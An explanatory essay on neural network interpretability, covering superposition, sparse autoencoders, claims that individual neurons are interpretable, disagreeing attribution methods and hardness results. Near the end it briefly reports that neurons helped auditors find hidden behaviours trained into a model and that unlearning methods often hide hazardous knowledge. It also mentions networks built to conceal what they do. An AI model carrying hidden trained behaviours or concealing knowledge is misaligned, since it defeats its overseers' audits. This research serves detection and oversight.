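In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model's neurons (hidden units). They traced the groups of about a hundred connected neurons behind particular behaviours, called circuits, and could change the model's output by adjusting neurons in them. A few years earlier, most researchers in the field would have expected this to fail because they thought single neurons could not be interpreted.

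### Three features in two numbers

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers found many such neurons, which they call polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are poor units for people to study, even though they are the obvious units of a network's arithmetic.

The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, and it can do so by storing them as overlapping patterns. Suppose it has three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

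> A = (1, 0)
>
> B = (−0.5, 0.87)
>
> C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features that are present by adding their directions. To read a feature back, a later unit multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, reading A gives 1, while reading B or C gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. These unwanted readings are called interference. A ReLU sets them to zero here because they are negative.

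| Features present | Stored numbers | Readings of A, B and C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone and at half strength when two occur together, but three cancel out. It therefore works well only for features that seldom occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of cases, but this rises to half of all cases if each is present half the time.

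Neither stored number has a meaning of its own. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so someone who looked only at that number would see a unit that reacts to all three.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates how two neurons could represent five concepts. If the five directions form a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and interfere by +0.31, which a ReLU doesn't remove. A bias of −0.31 would remove it but would also lower the correct reading to 0.69. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so adding neurons makes room for many more concepts. The post describes a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

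However, neurons can be mixed even when a network has enough dimensions to keep its features separate. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including features at right angles that don't line up with the neurons. Two features stored as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features.

Researchers who accepted superposition tried to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites the first network's internal values as a sum of a few of them. Given enough examples from the triangle, it could learn the three directions and rewrite (1, 0) as "A". On real language models the rewriting lost a lot, so the features didn't explain the whole model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the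 time at a single layer made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### The case for reading neurons after all

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. In one famous circuit, a second look shows that no later neuron recovers a car feature from several dog neurons, although the feature had appeared to be stored across them for that purpose.

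Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, the image classifier that early researchers studied most. They could make sense of hardly any neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep networks learn, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Varying the network's size over a 300-fold range made little difference. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader categories, such as cars of many kinds, whereas superposition predicts that they would mix more unrelated things.

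The evidence for language models is more preliminary. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

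The tools and the models have improved since then, but the two figures are hard to compare because they depend so much on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this "recursive generalization" and considers it one job with offshoots. That is reasonable if one has watched the neuron develop during training. Without that history, an ingenious person could probably connect almost any two triggers. Cammarata also concedes that the percentage shifts with the thresholds one chooses.

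In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

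They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. They also revisited the objection that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

This criterion is more objective than judging whether two triggers belong together, but it answers only half of the original complaint. Anyone who wants to predict when the "John" neuron will activate still has to know about both the Gospel and the password cracker, and the automatic description of its triggers doesn't mention John at all.

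*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested whether short descriptions of neurons can predict what they do. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is fairly easy because random text is mostly about something else. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the network's predictions worse, and then put back values guessed from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions capture most of what these neurons do when strongly active, but miss a sizeable part.

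### Clean parts and long explanations

If only a few neurons matter for each token, people might be able to follow them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which they call a modest effect on its abilities. But together those activations matter a good deal. Under a simple scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, cutting the training compute by about 44% would raise the loss by the same amount. With an exponent of 0.1, the cut would be about 25%.

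Their figure came from one model, a "mixture of experts" that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models, measuring how many neurons each must keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the ordinary models, which use all their neurons for every token, the share needed fell with size. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed went up, because larger models have so many more neurons.

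| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000, rising to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000, rising to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000, rising to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000, rising to 170,000 |

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, however clear each one is, so a useful explanation usually has to select among them. These figures don't contradict Cammarata's claim about how many jobs a neuron has, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. They also cover everything the model needs to predict a token, whereas each of the hundred-neuron circuits accounts for one behaviour.

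The choice of texts used to test the descriptions also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people want to look inside models mainly because they fear surprises, so the descriptions ought to be tested on gibberish, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to break a model's rules. A simple standard is whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone.

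Even if every neuron were readable, neurons would still have to pass information through the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The pressure to save space is much greater in this stream than in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the stream but not in the neurons of their MLP layers, which are the neurons in this dispute, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The triangle is a model of such a stream. A neuron that writes B into it shifts the input of a neuron that reads A by −0.5, though the two may be unrelated.

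Two components that never act together on real text can still have a strong connection in the network's weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights. Someone who reads the weights like a wiring diagram will therefore find connections that do nothing. Neurons may well be better units of analysis than most people thought, but the connections between them remain hard to interpret without watching the network run.

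### Explanations that disagree

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard statistical analysis of the time found activity in the salmon's brain that matched the emotions in the pictures. The analysis covered thousands of measurements without correcting for their number, so some matched by accident. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that tools for explaining networks have the same weakness. Heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

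A random network still gives similar internal values for similar inputs, so a tool can find a "feature" for the word "Tokyo" that comes from the text rather than from training. A sensible precaution is to run the same tool on an untrained network, as the Othello researchers did with their probe. Méloux and colleagues would go further and treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, to be tested against explicit alternatives.

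A more basic problem is that several different explanations of the same decision can be correct. Suppose a bank's network refuses anyone who has a low income or has missed a payment, and it refuses an applicant with a low income and a missed payment. One method measures each fact's importance by removing it from the application. Removing either fact alone doesn't change the decision, so both score 0. Another method starts with an application that has neither problem and adds each fact alone. Either one leads to a refusal, so both score 1. A popular compromise, the Shapley value, adds the facts in every possible order and averages each one's effect, so both score 0.5.

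All the arithmetic is right, but the scores measure different things. An applicant deciding what to change needs to know that fixing either problem alone won't help, and a single score for each fact can't show this. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared popular methods of this type and found that they often differed on which features mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods.

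### Questions with no fast general method

Even a precise question can be hard to answer. To establish that a low income guarantees a refusal, one must show that the network would refuse every possible application with a low income. If an application consists of 50 yes-or-no facts, fixing one of them leaves 2⁴⁹ possible applications, about 563 trillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 18 years.

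In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could always avoid such a search. They compared decision trees (which test one condition at a time), single units with a yes-or-no output, and networks of several layers. In the table, "fast" means a method exists whose running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. "Hard" means computer scientists expect no such method to handle every case.

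| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single unit | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | hard |
| Do these facts alone guarantee it? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | hard | fast | hard |
| How many applications with these facts get the same answer? | fast | hard | hard |

Networks do worst, which supports the common belief that they are harder to explain. But the table also shows that even for a decision tree, the usual example of a readable model, one question is hard to answer in general. Ranking models by how explainable they are therefore makes little sense without specifying the question.

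Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results about circuits in 2025. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's answer is hard, and many such questions stay hard even if one restricts the network's shape or accepts an approximate answer. Some more modest questions are easy. If the complete network gives the right answer and the network with every unit switched off doesn't, then switching off the units in any fixed order must make the answer go wrong at some point. The circuit left just before that point works, but removing the next unit breaks it. With 1,000 units, one can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. At least one unit in the resulting circuit is essential, though the circuit may also contain many units it doesn't need.

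These proofs are about the worst case. Training even a tiny network is also hard in the worst case, as Blum and Rivest proved, yet engineers train huge ones. Networks trained on real data may likewise be much easier to explain than the specially built ones in the proofs. The proofs therefore do not rule out discovering why a particular network refused a particular loan.

It does mean that nobody should expect a method that quickly finds the smallest explanation for every network, and that a method that usually works may fail without anyone noticing. A proposed change to an application is easy to check by running the network on the changed application, but it is harder to check that no smaller change would work. If someone claims that certain facts guarantee a refusal, the only counterexample may be an application that nobody thought to try. This would matter most with a network built to hide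 what it does.

### Whether a theory of training would help

The lack of a theory doesn't cause the hardness results, which hold whatever anyone learns about training. A theory could still show that training tends to produce networks that are easy to explain, or show which methods work on them. Simon and colleagues compare their theory of training to physics and the study of finished networks to biology. They expect the two to support each other, with work on training giving work on mechanisms a firmer foundation.

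The field lacks foundations, including a generally accepted definition of a feature. The argument over whether 90% of poles have a single function is partly about what counts as a feature. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) makes the same complaint about circuits, which people discuss as natural parts of a network without a clear rule for where one ends and the next begins.

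Most researchers have worked on the assumption that a feature is a direction in the space of a network's internal values. Going further in that direction should strengthen the feature, and adding two directions should combine two features, as in the triangle. In an update in their publication series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers concede that the field will have to start again if representations turn out not to be linear in this sense.

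*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to the hypothesis in ordinary language models. In one, adding a single direction steers a model towards any of four behaviours, including a negative tone, depending only on the strength of the addition. In another, two directions each steer towards their own behaviour, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third.

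One could object that Hewitt used gradient descent to search for these directions, so they may not be features the model uses. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a direction natural, and invites critics to do so. The objection seems right, since changing a direction can affect a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. But without a definition, researchers can't say in advance when the assumption will hold. Biologists know when to trust a microscope because physicists worked out how lenses form images, but interpretability researchers have no comparable theory for most of their methods.

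Theory already explains a mechanism in one case. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out how to build, without any training, a part of a language model that stores facts. A Hebbian memory compares a question with a stored key for each fact and adds up the answers, each multiplied by how well its key matches. With three keys arranged like the triangle, a question that fits one key exactly would match the three by 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If a ReLU removes the negative matches, only the right answer remains.

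The memory that Garcia and colleagues constructed needs about as few weights as possible. Picking one answer out of F possibilities takes log₂F bits, so storing F facts takes F × log₂F bits, which is about 10,000 bits for a thousand facts and 20 million for a million. Experimenters had already found that trained language models store facts at close to this rate, and Garcia and colleagues give the first theoretical account of how that is possible. Because they built the memory themselves, they know how it stores each fact and can change one without retraining. Researchers would have to examine trained models to find out whether gradient descent arrives at the same design.

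Even a complete theory of training wouldn't tell one applicant why the bank's network refused them. It might predict that the network will be wrong about 3% of applicants and will learn the effect of income before that of rarer facts. But the reason for a refusal depends on particular weights and a particular application, which a theory that describes averages leaves out by design.

Researchers do not need a theory of training to find the reasons inside a trained network. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body in a circuit, long before anyone knew how an embryo grows a heart. Researchers likewise found the copyright tag in the horse pictures, and the step from Dallas to Texas, without being able to predict what training would produce.

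A single decision can also raise both kinds of "why". If an examination of the network shows that it refused the applicant because of their postcode, that explains the refusal, but the applicant may well ask why a postcode should matter. The answer could be that few people there had repaid their loans, or that the bank's staff had turned down most applicants from there and the network learned to imitate the staff. Finding out would require looking at the training data and at what training does with such data. A better theory would help, but the bank's old records would probably help more.

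Deep networks are hard to explain partly because theory is missing. Without it, researchers don't know the limits of their instruments, and they get into disputes about words that only a definition could settle. Even with a complete theory, the explanations would still be long, there would still be several correct ones, and some questions would still be hard.

### Understanding a model well enough

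Several philosophers argue that full transparency is the wrong goal. Kathleen Creel distinguished three things one might want to know about a complex program: the algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened on one particular run with its hardware and data. Someone can know one without knowing the others. The team whose training broke when a rounding rule changed knew the algorithm but needed to know what had happened during the run.

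Emily Sullivan argued that scientists may fail to learn about the world from a network because they lack independent evidence connecting what the model has picked up to the thing they are studying, and that the network's opacity is often not the main reason. On her view, a network that recognises skin cancer from photographs can contribute to understanding because doctors already have good reason to think a mole's appearance is related to the disease. A network meant to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces has no such support, and examining all its weights would not supply it.

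Will Fleisher defended simplified explanations, including those of LIME, the method that showed a classifier was relying on the snow behind a husky. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are strictly false, such as a gas whose molecules take up no space. A simplified account of a network can give understanding in the same way if it is accurate about what matters for its purpose and people know what it leaves out.

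This seems right, and it makes the demand for explanation easier to meet. The rejected applicant needs to know which changes would lead to a loan. A regulator needs to know whether postcodes affect decisions, and can often find out by changing the postcode on many applications, without examining the inside of the network. An engineer who has to repair a fault needs to understand the mechanism, at least in the part that went wrong.

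Partial understanding is already useful for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods could, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the job. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to help show that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it, which a test of the model's answers alone could miss.

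But some purposes require a nearly complete explanation. Someone who has to promise that a model will never act dangerously needs a claim that holds for every input, including inputs nobody has thought of. An explanation that covers 73% of a neuron's effect, or a quarter of the prompts, is not enough, because the dangerous behaviour may be in the part it leaves out.
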